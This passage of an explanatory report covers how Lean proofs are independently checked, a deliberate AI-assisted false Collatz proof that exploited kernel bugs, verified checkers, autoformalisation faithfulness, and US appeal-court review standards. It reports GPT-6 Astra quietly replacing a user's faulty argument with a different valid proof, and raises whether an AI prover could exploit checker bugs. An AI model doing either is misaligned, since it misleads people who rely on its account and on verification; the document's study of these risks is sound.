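| nanoda | Written independently in the language Rust | 19:05, after 28 minutes |
| con-leche | Written in Lean, with a proof that it is sound | 21:19, after 3 minutes |
| lean4lean | Written in Lean, partly as a copy of the official design | About 21:55 |

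Five files exceeded lean4lean's default limit on the number of steps, but passed once Sutherland raised it. The older version of con-leche that came with Lean couldn't check the proof because it lacked support for one kind of definition, so he used a newer version. Sutherland ran his checks with the help of Claude Code, which is made by the company whose AI wrote the proof. He published the files and commands, so anyone concerned about that connection can repeat the checks without Claude Code.

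### A false proof that passed two checkers

Four months earlier, two of these programs, Lean's kernel and nanoda, had accepted a false proof that the Collatz conjecture is wrong. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Ramana Kumar, a specialist in verified software, published the Lean "disproof" on 25 July 2026, having produced it with AI assistance.

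The disproof exploited a bug that let Lean's kernel accept a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the disproof used nothing specific to the Collatz conjecture. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short example and reported it. De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour later.

Nanoda had a different bug. According to de Moura, Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of complicated definition. Nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated mistake made it overlook a mismatched name elsewhere. Kumar's proof put an expression that nanoda would wrongly accept in the part that Lean's kernel didn't check. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their mistake, and the false proof passed only because the copy of nanoda was a week old. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

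Kumar knew that the proof was false. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the proof as a cheeky part of the launch of his company, which uses a rival proof checker. Everyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat. The post records a bet on whether, within a year, a false proof of this kind will also pass review by people and AI. The trick would be much harder to find in a proof as long as Alpöge's.

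### Is a second checker worth having?

Lawrence Paulson, a longtime developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, took the episode as evidence against storing proofs for a second checker. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't work either. He writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. The stored proofs also take up a great deal of memory.

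He also argues that systems of this kind are more likely to break down, because the logics that use proof objects tend to have complicated features built into their kernels. Set theory and simpler type theories assume very little, and their users derive features such as recursive definitions from those few assumptions. The derivations are laborious, but they lie outside the kernel, where a mistake can't introduce a contradiction. Lean's bug was in the kind of feature that Paulson would derive. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends HOL Light and HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

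Two days after Paulson's criticism, De Moura published an account of the bug that defends independent checking without mentioning Paulson. The false proof needed separate bugs in two programs, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to help the Lean team search for more bugs. They found several more in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. De Moura also argues that proof terms let the kernel check a proof in isolation from the software that produced it.

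Selsam's results are the best reply to Paulson's point about the missing track record, though an incomplete one. They show that nanoda would have stopped proofs that exploited those mistakes, but people found the mistakes by searching for them, not because nanoda had rejected somebody's proof. Kumar's proof also shows that a second checker offers less protection against someone who knows which checkers their proof must pass. The confidence justified by agreement among several checkers depends on how likely they are to fail together.

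Paulson's case for small kernels looks stronger. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a tool he built in August that constructs all of Lean's inductive types, the family of definitions involved in the bug, from five basic ones. The tool also proves that the constructed types obey the expected rules. This is much like the derivation Paulson had in mind, and Lean's developers are now working on simpler kernels. But stored proofs have an advantage that Paulson undervalues. Volunteers could check Alpöge's proof with several programs other than the one that made it. If the system had discarded its proofs, they could only have rerun the original code in the same proof assistant.

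### Checkers that come with a proof

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, thought the real remedy was a checker mathematically proved never to accept a false theorem. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda to justify each step in set theory as it ran. The result could handle a large part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. He later had Claude write a new checker, con-leche, and prove once and for all that it is sound. Lean began shipping con-leche in October, as de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*.

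The proof interprets everything that con-leche accepts as a statement about sets. Each type corresponds to a set, and each term of that type to a member of the set. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, so if con-leche ever accepted a proof of one, that proof would be a member of a set with no members, which is impossible. This rules out programming mistakes of the kind Kumar exploited. It also answers doubts about Lean's logic itself, provided that the underlying set theory is consistent.

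De Moura reports that, even with the extra assurance, con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

There is some circularity here, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. Paulson, in *Talk on Formal Verification*, a 2016 message to a mailing list, called it "perverse" to trust proof assistants to verify themselves. But a bug in the official kernel would matter only if the soundness proof depended on it by accident, or if Claude had deliberately exploited it. Claude wrote both that proof and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a suspicious reader might worry about a deliberate exploit. Breitner reports that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

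Attempts to verify checkers have also exposed errors. Carneiro reports in *Lean4Lean* that a separate project to verify lean4lean uncovered a soundness bug, which was then fixed. Lean4lean had also inherited the bug behind the false Collatz proof. Its verification had not yet reached the faulty part, and de Moura believes that completing it would have revealed the bug.

Size could become a problem before soundness does. De Moura writes that the current method of checking exported proofs can't handle the largest projects. One already exceeds 50 million lines, and some people propose libraries of more than a billion.

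### What people still have to trust

The proof about con-leche assumes that a form of set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, remains consistent with the addition of infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", sets too large for ZFC to prove that they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) goes further and shows that Lean and this extended set theory prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which concerns whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A Lean proof of any statement that can be expressed in those terms is therefore as trustworthy as a proof from the extended axioms, which most mathematicians would be astonished to find contradictory.

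A compiler bug is a more ordinary risk. The proof concerns con-leche's source code, but a computer runs a compiler's translation of that code. Breitner therefore used AI to rewrite con-leche in Rust, and proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking method. The two versions use different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Con-ron also accepted Alpöge's proof.

The checkers also depend on the operating system and the hardware. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and mathematicians have cited this as a reason to distrust computer proofs. Kubota replies that human brains are also subject to physical disturbance, and that repeating a check on independent machines quickly makes such errors very unlikely. Repetition doesn't help with a fault that all the machines share, such as a design error in a common processor. To have affected the check of the Riemann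 hypothesis, such a fault would have had to make several differently written programs accept the same invalid proof.

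## What does a machine-checked proof leave unchecked?

A sound checker guarantees that any proof it accepts establishes the formal statement. People still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. The checker's approval also doesn't show that a written version of the proof is correct, or explain why the theorem is true.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. On the Xena Project blog, Buzzard gives a plausible attempt to state it in Lean:

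```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ does not equal *c*ⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than zero fixes it.

The faulty version is false, so nobody could prove it and mistake the result for a proof of Fermat's theorem. However, Lean would accept a short proof that it is false, which a careless reader might take for a disproof of Fermat's theorem. Statements that are weaker than intended are more dangerous, because a valid proof of one passes every test that software can apply.

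The Riemann hypothesis had a near miss of this kind. It concerns the zeta function, and Mathlib's version is that if zeta is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. Zeta has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0. As Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains, Mathlib's construction therefore gives zeta a meaningless value at 1, about −0.977. The formal statement that the mathematician David Loeffler first announced did not exclude 1, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the meaningless value had been 0, that statement would have been false for a reason unconnected with prime numbers. The value is not 0, so excluding 1 makes no difference, which Lean can also prove.

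A person can read that statement in a minute, although its words depend on definitions elsewhere in Mathlib. Other statements need far more reading. Buzzard describes a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The crucial definitions, including those of most of the "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern, are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully.

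He considers the proof's existence by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This reasoning works for many kinds of mistake. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and unprovable. But a definition that was too broad would make the theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof is little evidence against that kind of mistake.

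Sometimes the Lean code released with a paper does not state the paper's main theorem, so a computer has not checked that result. Buzzard counts around 38 such cases, about 13%, among the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, and Buzzard suspects that the company published before some of the formal proofs were complete.

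### When the written proof is a different proof

Mathematicians increasingly use AI to translate written proofs into Lean, which they call autoformalisation. If Lean accepts the translation, it is tempting to conclude that the written proof was correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show with a small example why this does not follow. The theorem is that

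*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and says that both factors are nonnegative. The factorisation is wrong. At *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but the product equals −1. The factor *x* − 1 is also negative whenever *x* is below 1, so the argument would fail even if the factorisation were right.

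When asked to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles, the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². The theorem follows because (*x* − 1)² is never negative and *x* + 1 is nonnegative when *x* ≥ −1. Lean verified the theorem, but it did not check the argument the user had supplied.

This happens because the AI revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and Lean tests only whether the code proves the statement. If the written proof is wrong, a faithful translation can never pass, so the AI has to find a different proof. That proof helps a reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it doesn't show whether the written proof is right. People who use Lean to look for faulty steps in an argument may also miss them, because the translation may silently repair them.

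Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid obeying these equations to infinite speed. It released a written paper and a Lean proof.

One of the differences is in a lemma, a smaller result used to prove the main theorem. The lemma limits how large the solution to an equation involving a known function can get. A function's first derivative measures how fast the function changes, its second derivative measures how fast the first derivative changes, and so on. In the paper, limits on the known function and its first four derivatives are enough to limit the size of the solution. The closest theorem in the Lean code also needs a limit on the fifth derivative. The Lean code still needs one more derivative than the paper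 when the lemma limits the solution's derivatives as well as its size.

The Lean theorem is weaker than the paper's lemma because it needs more information to reach the same conclusion. If a function's first four derivatives are well controlled but its fifth is enormous, the lemma still gives a useful bound on the solution, while the Lean theorem gives a very poor one.

The theorem about fluids stands, because the Lean proof uses the weaker lemma and Lean has checked every step. Lean has not checked the written argument where it differs from the code. Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper is wrong, and its version of this lemma appears to be right. Both proofs break the function into waves and work only if the finer waves shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite. In two dimensions, they must shrink faster than the inverse square of the frequency. Four derivatives make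 them shrink with the inverse cube, which is enough, and the Lean proof uses the inverse fourth power. But a person has to check the paper's version by hand, as with any other paper.

A second, deeper difference from the written proof is that, for a bound on the effect of pressure, the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that such papers need the same peer review as any others. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that many of the written and formal proofs in OpenAI's October release diverge "in subtle or significant ways".

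If the Lean proof were translated back into English, someone would still have to check the translation against the code. AI can help with such comparisons. When Bastounis and colleagues named the lemma and the inequality they suspected, GPT-6 Astra described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. They still had to confirm the findings themselves, work they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

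### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful automatic translation is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem in every case.

They imagine a textbook that gives an equation containing a number *n* and some unknowns. The author defines *N* as the smallest *n* for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1), and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The remark looks trivial because it holds for every number, but *r* is undefined if *N* does not exist.

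Suppose the equation is *x* + *y* = *n*. It always has a solution (*x* = *n*, *y* = 0), so no such *N* exists. But Mathlib's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes *N* equal to 0 and *r* equal to 1, and Lean accepts the remark. A faithful translator should have refused, because the original text refers to a number that doesn't exist.

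To know when to refuse, the translator must decide whether the equation has no solution for some *n*. A machine that could solve the halting problem could check one value of *n* at a time, but it would search for ever if every value had a solution. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can get every such case right, even with that machine's help, and that more elaborate definitions make the problem harder without limit.

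The theorem applies only to a translator that must always either translate a text faithfully or declare that it can't be translated, not to one that may answer "I can't tell whether *N* exists". A translator could also make the missing fact an explicit premise, so that the Lean theorem begins "if *N* exists". Human translators can't decide every case either, and a mathematician who defines a number this way is expected to prove that it exists. So the result rules out a perfect automatic translator, but it gives little indication of how often a good one would fail on proofs people actually write.

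Ordinary translation errors are a better reason for caution. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 verified Lean declarations, and Hales lists the project among the year's milestones. Meta reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who read the code, could not find one without a fatal error. Another Lean user, Brian Nugent, read the algebraic geometry and found that the project had proved exactly the results already in Mathlib. These are two readers' judgements about parts of a large project. Still, Meta had tested its translations for faithfulness, mainly by having other AI systems read them, and those systems missed errors that people found quickly.

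### Certainty without understanding

People disputed whether to trust proofs they cannot read long before AI wrote mathematics. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued against trying to formally prove computer programs correct. They held that a mathematical proof is a message that people come to believe through a social process. Its author explains it to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal. Other mathematicians then restate it in their own terms, generalise it and build on it, and mistakes tend to surface along the way. This can be slow. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw.

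They thought formal proofs could never go through this process because nobody could really read them. People would either believe them "as a pure act of faith" or not at all.

In *Letter to the Editor*, Pomerantz (1979), a manager of business computing, thanked the journal for explaining why he should not look for formal proofs of his company's programs. The journal printed *Letter to the Editor* (1979) by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport as a rebuttal, although he had meant it as a protest against the publisher's willingness to print algorithms without an argument that they worked. In a later note on his letter, Lamport credits De Millo and colleagues with excellent observations but objects that they offered a false choice between ignoring verification and believing its most naive advocates.

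Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accepted that proof is a social process but denied that formal checking conflicts with it. People trust the machine code that a compiler produces, though nobody reads it. They also pointed out that the social process has limits. Referees spent three years on Hales's original proof of the Kepler conjecture and believed it was correct, but could not check it thoroughly. Some theorems may have no short proof.

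De Millo and colleagues have turned out to be largely wrong about belief. Lean's maintainers were fully confident in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a day after its release, when nobody had read it. Their confidence rested on a social process around the statement and the checkers. Mathematicians had argued about Mathlib's wording years earlier, and dozens of people compiled the code for themselves.

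De Millo and colleagues had a stronger case about what a proof does once people believe it. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp and use elsewhere. In the past, nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without understanding some of the ideas that made it work, but AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI gave an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not a solution.

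This is partly a disagreement about the word "solution". An engineer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true can use a Lean proof without understanding it, but a mathematician who wants to adapt the method to a new problem has to understand it. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that the opposite failure, an inspiring argument with gaps, is at least as serious, because other mathematicians may be unsure whether they can build on it.

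Three results announced on 20 November 2026 show how far certainty and understanding can separate. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists them in order of how well people had "digested" them:

1. The Euler equations describe a fluid without friction. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved, with heavy use of AI, that its motion can break down even without an outside force. They wrote a proof that people can read.
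2. Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. The general strategy is clear and the paper is "technically human-readable", but it still needs a proper professional write-up.
3. Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis existed only in Lean. Early analysis suggested which areas of mathematics it drew on, but people had yet to extract the strategy.

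All three had a Lean proof, so Lean alone would not reveal this order. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes mathematicians using Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing an explanation. The explanation may come later. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau of Anthropic released a rewritten proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, down from 17 million.

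Understanding a proof can also help readers catch errors that the kernel cannot. For example, they may notice that a supposedly deep theorem has a suspiciously easy proof, and then discover that the formal statement was too weak.

### Formalising claims outside mathematics

De Millo and colleagues raised a further objection that applies well beyond mathematics. People's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. Asperti and colleagues quote W. D. Maurer's 1979 reply that showing a program is correct takes a formal step and an informal one, and that neither is valid without the other. The formal step shows that the program meets its specification, and the informal step confirms that the specification describes what the program's users want.

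In mathematics the informal step is often short because mathematicians already agree on their definitions. The step is harder in physics. Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026) find in *FormalScience* that specialised notation makes arguments harder to translate into Lean. For everyday claims, people may not have agreed on the definitions.

Suppose a railway company says that trains on one line are on average less than five minutes late. Before anyone can write this in Lean, the company and its passengers must agree whether to measure lateness at every station or only the last one, which months to include, and how to count a cancelled train. If cancelled trains don't count, the company can improve its average by cancelling the trains that are running latest. Both sides must also accept the recorded arrival times, because Lean would treat them as premises and could not check whether somebody had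 altered them.

They would also need a rule for unexpected cases. If the line ran no trains, the average delay would be zero minutes divided by zero trains. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so the company could prove that its trains were punctual.

Most of the disagreement is about these choices. Once people have settled them, the remaining arithmetic is so simple that a formal proof adds almost nothing. Formal checking is probably more useful where people have agreed on a long set of rules that interact in complicated ways, as in parts of a tax code.

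If the claim is only probable, people must also agree on a model of the probabilities. Lean can prove that a 90% chance of rain follows from a particular weather model and today's measurements. Checking whether the model describes the weather well requires observation.

Some terms are useful because nobody has defined them exactly. A law that requires drivers to take "reasonable care" lets a court consider cases that the legislators never imagined. To formalise the term, the legislators would have to decide those cases in advance.

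## How do appeal courts review a decision without retrying the case?

A judge or jury decides whether a driver in an accident took "reasonable care". If the losing side thinks the decision was wrong, it can usually ask a higher court to review it. The appeal judges seldom hear from anyone who saw the accident. They read the record of the first trial, listen to the lawyers' arguments, and decide whether the result can stand.

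US federal courts have detailed rules for reviewing both trials and decisions by government agencies, such as a new safety standard for cars. In both cases the judges largely confine themselves to the record, which is the fixed body of evidence, filings and stated reasons from the original proceedings. A trial record includes the transcript, the exhibits and the judge's rulings. The record of a new regulation includes the studies the agency relied on, public comments and the agency's published explanation. If a witness lied at the trial and nobody exposed the lie there, the record will contain the lie and nothing to contradict it.

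### How wrong must a decision look?

Appeal judges often leave a decision in place even though they would have decided differently. The standard of review sets how wrong a decision must look before they overturn it, and it depends on the kind of question they are reviewing.

| What the judges are reviewing | Standard of review | They overturn it if |
|---|---|---|
| A lower court's reading of the law | Fresh review, or *de novo* | They think the reading is wrong |
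| A trial judge's finding of fact | Clear error | The finding is implausible in light of the whole record |
| The evidence for a guilty verdict | Sufficiency of the evidence | No rational jury or judge could have found guilt beyond a reasonable doubt |
| An agency's policy choice | Arbitrary or capricious | The choice is unreasonable, or the agency has not reasonably explained it |

The leading case on clear error is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985). In 1975 the city offered a job running its recreational facilities to a 24-year-old man, passing over the only woman who applied, a 39-year-old schoolteacher. The trial judge found that the city had rejected her because of her sex. An appeal court read the same evidence and disagreed. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's finding because appeal judges may not overturn a plausible account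 of the evidence, even if they are convinced they would have weighed it differently.

Two courts can therefore reach opposite findings about the same events without either making a clear error. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cooper v. Harris*, a federal trial court had found that North Carolina drew its congressional districts by race, while a state court had found that it did not. The justices said that the evidence may support two plausible views, and that they had to decide only whether the federal court's view was permissible. An appeal court that upholds a finding of fact has judged it reasonable, but may still think it false.

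The test for criminal convictions comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979). Jackson, whom a Virginia court had convicted of first-degree murder, argued that the evidence was too weak. Until then, federal judges reviewing a state conviction had asked only whether there was any evidence of guilt. The justices adopted a stricter test, under which judges view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and ask whether "any rational trier of fact" could have found guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. They upheld Jackson's conviction under this test.

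This test is almost purely a check of inferential support. The judges assume that the jury believed the prosecution's witnesses, and ask whether their evidence, if true, is enough to convict. The test can expose a gap in the case. For example, the Louisiana Supreme Court (2023) agreed that prosecutors had not proved that a defendant shot the victim, or that he knew beforehand that his cousin intended to rob the man. But the test does not protect against a confident witness who is mistaken.

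Judges can also disagree about what a rational jury could conclude. In *Wright v. West* (1992), which concerned a theft conviction, Virginia's highest court and a federal trial court found the evidence sufficient. A federal appeal court found it insufficient, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that it was sufficient.

In England and Wales, by contrast, the Court of Appeal must allow an appeal if it thinks the conviction is "unsafe", under the Criminal Appeal Act 1968, as amended in 1995. The judges form their own view, and they can hear fresh evidence when they think justice requires it. They can quash a conviction simply because they are left with a doubt, even if a rational jury could have convicted, but they rarely do so without fresh evidence or a legal mistake at the trial.

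### Who was better placed to judge?

The usual argument for deference is that the original decision-maker had advantages that the appeal judges lack. In *Anderson*, the justices reasoned that a trial judge sees and hears the witnesses, and becomes good at finding facts because that is most of the job. They added that appeal judges who repeated this work would probably improve its accuracy "only negligibly", while using a great deal of the courts' resources.

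None of this applies to a question of law, which appeal judges review afresh. They can read a statute as well as a trial judge can, and they usually sit in panels of three or more. If they deferred to each trial judge's reading, the same words could also mean different things in neighbouring courtrooms.

The boundary between fact and law is sometimes hard to defend, because a finding of fact can settle whether a government has violated somebody's constitutional rights. Zobrosky argues that clear-error review is beneficial in most cases but inadequate for some of these constitutional ones.

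Deference also has a basis unrelated to accuracy. The US Constitution gives defendants a right to trial by jury, and Congress gives agencies the power to make certain policy choices. An appeal court has no authority to make these decisions itself, even if it would make them better. It can still insist that an agency actually make the choice and explain it, and this has led to the most demanding rules about reasoning in American law.

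### Holding an agency to its reasons

The central rule comes from a dispute about shares. In the late 1930s the managers of Federal Water Service Corporation, a utility holding company, wanted to reorganise it and needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. While the SEC considered successive plans, the managers bought 12,407 of the company's 159,269 preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the latest plan, those shares would have become stock with a book value of about $1.16 million.

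The SEC found no fraud or concealment, but it ruled that the managers could only hand back the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It said it was applying a principle courts had already established, that people in positions of trust may not make such purchases, even honestly.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the justices held that courts had established no such principle. The SEC also argued that managers largely control the timing of a reorganisation and that its long experience of such cases justified a strict rule. The justices accepted that the SEC had the power to deal with abuses of that control, but it had not relied on its experience when it made the order. They said its action must be "measured by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done", and sent the case back.

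The same opinion restates the opposite rule for lower courts. If a trial judge reaches the correct result for a bad reason, an appeal court must uphold the judgment. When the right reason is a legal one, the appeal judges can supply it themselves, so sending the case back would waste time. But they can't supply a policy judgement that Congress entrusted to the SEC and that the SEC never made. Courts are also more lenient with Congress than with agencies. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, notes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress did not state.

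Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought the SEC's reasons were clear enough and that the Court was merely requiring it "to use more words". The later outcome supported his view. Casebriefs' *SEC v. Chenery Corp* records that the SEC reconsidered the problem and reached the same result, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1947. The managers gained only a better explanation, but it may still have been useful to others, because the SEC now had a stated policy that managers at other companies could read and hold it to.

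### The missing airbags

Forty years after the first Chenery decision, the justices set out what they look for in an agency's reasoning. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co* (1983), a rule is normally arbitrary if the agency:

1. relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
2. entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem;
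3. gave an explanation that conflicts with the evidence it had; or
4. gave an explanation so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it.

Judges can look for all four without knowing which policy is best. But they need to know the law, and Bolinder (2026) stresses that they must first decide for themselves whether Congress gave the agency the power to act.

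The case concerned protection in car crashes. Too few Americans wore seatbelts, so in 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered manufacturers to fit devices that work without any action by the passenger. They could choose either airbags or automatic belts, which are attached to the door and close around the passenger. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency responsible, estimated that such devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, before the order took effect, the agency cancelled it. In outline, it argued as follows:

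- Manufacturers now plan to fit automatic belts in about 99% of new cars.
- Owners will be able to detach most of these belts and leave them detached.
- The order may therefore do little for safety, although it will cost about $1 billion.
- So the agency should cancel the whole order.

The agency's premises are about detachable belts, but its conclusion also rejects an airbag requirement. If detachable belts don't work, the obvious response is to stop accepting them and require airbags. The agency still regarded airbags as effective, yet "not one sentence" of its explanation discussed requiring them. All nine justices agreed that this was arbitrary.

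The justices could find the gap in the agency's reasoning without deciding whether airbags were worth the money. The agency could still reject an airbags-only rule if it gave adequate reasons. The justices did not require agencies to discuss every conceivable alternative, but airbags were one of the two options in the order the agency was cancelling, so it could hardly have overlooked them.

In court, the car manufacturers offered reasons the agency might have given, for example that airbags could be difficult to install in small cars and that the public might dislike them. Following Chenery, the justices refused to consider these arguments because the agency had not made them.

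The justices were less united on seatbelts. Surveys had found that people used automatic belts more than twice as often as ordinary ones. The agency set the surveys aside because many of the cars would not start unless the belt was fastened, and because their buyers were not typical motorists. The justices accepted this as within the agency's expertise, but five of them found another gap in its reasoning. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt works until somebody detaches it, so laziness would tend to keep it in use. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts sometimes, and the agency had not considered that many of them might leave an automatic belt attached. The other four justices thought the agency's explanation was adequate, though "by no means a model".

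The nine judges applied the same test to the same record. They agreed that the agency had skipped an option, but divided five to four over how fully it had to explain a prediction. An omission is probably easier to agree on because readers can confirm that a subject never comes up, but have no comparable way to check whether an explanation is good enough.

This time the result did change. According to a later brief from the U.S. Department of Justice, the rule that replaced the cancelled one required passive protection in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986.

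### Does the standard of review decide the case?

A recent decision shows that the outcome of a review can depend heavily on what the judges think an agency had to consider. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they approve it. In 2021 the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, approved an 88-mile line to carry oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. Its environmental report ran to more than 3,600 pages, including appendices, but did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining that the line would make possible. An appeal court held that the Board had ignored foreseeable effects, and cancelled the approval.

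Although the omission looks rather like the missing airbags, the Supreme Court reversed the appeal court by eight votes to none in May 2025, as SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* records. Five justices held that the Act covers the effects of the project itself, not those of separate projects, such as oil wells, that the Board doesn't regulate. On that reading, the Board had left out nothing it needed to include. They also held that courts should leave the amount of detail to the agency, provided that its final decision is "reasonable and reasonably explained", as quoted in Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025). The other three justices reached the same result on the narrower ground that the law did not allow the Board to reject a railway because of what it would carry.

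The Harvard Law Review's comment on *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) objects to how the majority chose its standard of review. The Act calls for a "detailed" statement, and the majority said that the meaning of "detailed" is a question of law, which would normally call for fresh review. Within a few sentences, however, they treated whether this report was detailed enough as a mainly factual question, which called for deference. The choice matters more since 2024, when the Supreme Court told courts in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* to use their own judgement on ambiguous statutes instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. The comment warns that the justices can now raise or lower deference for each statute by relabelling the question.

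Some evidence suggests that the labels once made little difference. The comment cites a study by Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein in which courts upheld about 64% of two agencies' decisions, whether they were reviewing a reading of a statute or a policy choice. But both kinds of review were deferential at the time, so the study can't show how much the standard matters now.

### When an error does not count

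Appeal judges may let a decision stand even when they find a mistake. Under the harmless-error rule, a conviction stands despite a violation of the defendant's constitutional rights if the prosecution shows beyond a reasonable doubt that the error did not contribute to the verdict. Without such a rule, any of the many small mistakes in a long trial could force a retrial.

In the railway decision, the majority similarly said that a deficient environmental report need not stop a project unless there is reason to believe the agency might have refused approval after a fuller study. In *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, Marotta, Stempel and Raphael expect more projects to go ahead as a result, even where a court finds an error.

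This is difficult because judges must estimate what would have happened without the mistake. In a criminal case they naturally ask how strong the other evidence was, which can easily lead them to ask whether the defendant was guilty. The Supreme Court has warned against asking about guilt. The proper question is whether the error affected this jury's verdict, not whether another jury would have convicted anyway. If judges confuse the two questions, which is easy to do, an appeal that began as an answer-blind check becomes a check by someone who has an answer in mind. In experiments on belief bias, students accepted invalid arguments because they believed the conclusions. This gives some reason to expect that judges who are sure of a defendant's guilt will underrate the flaws in the case.

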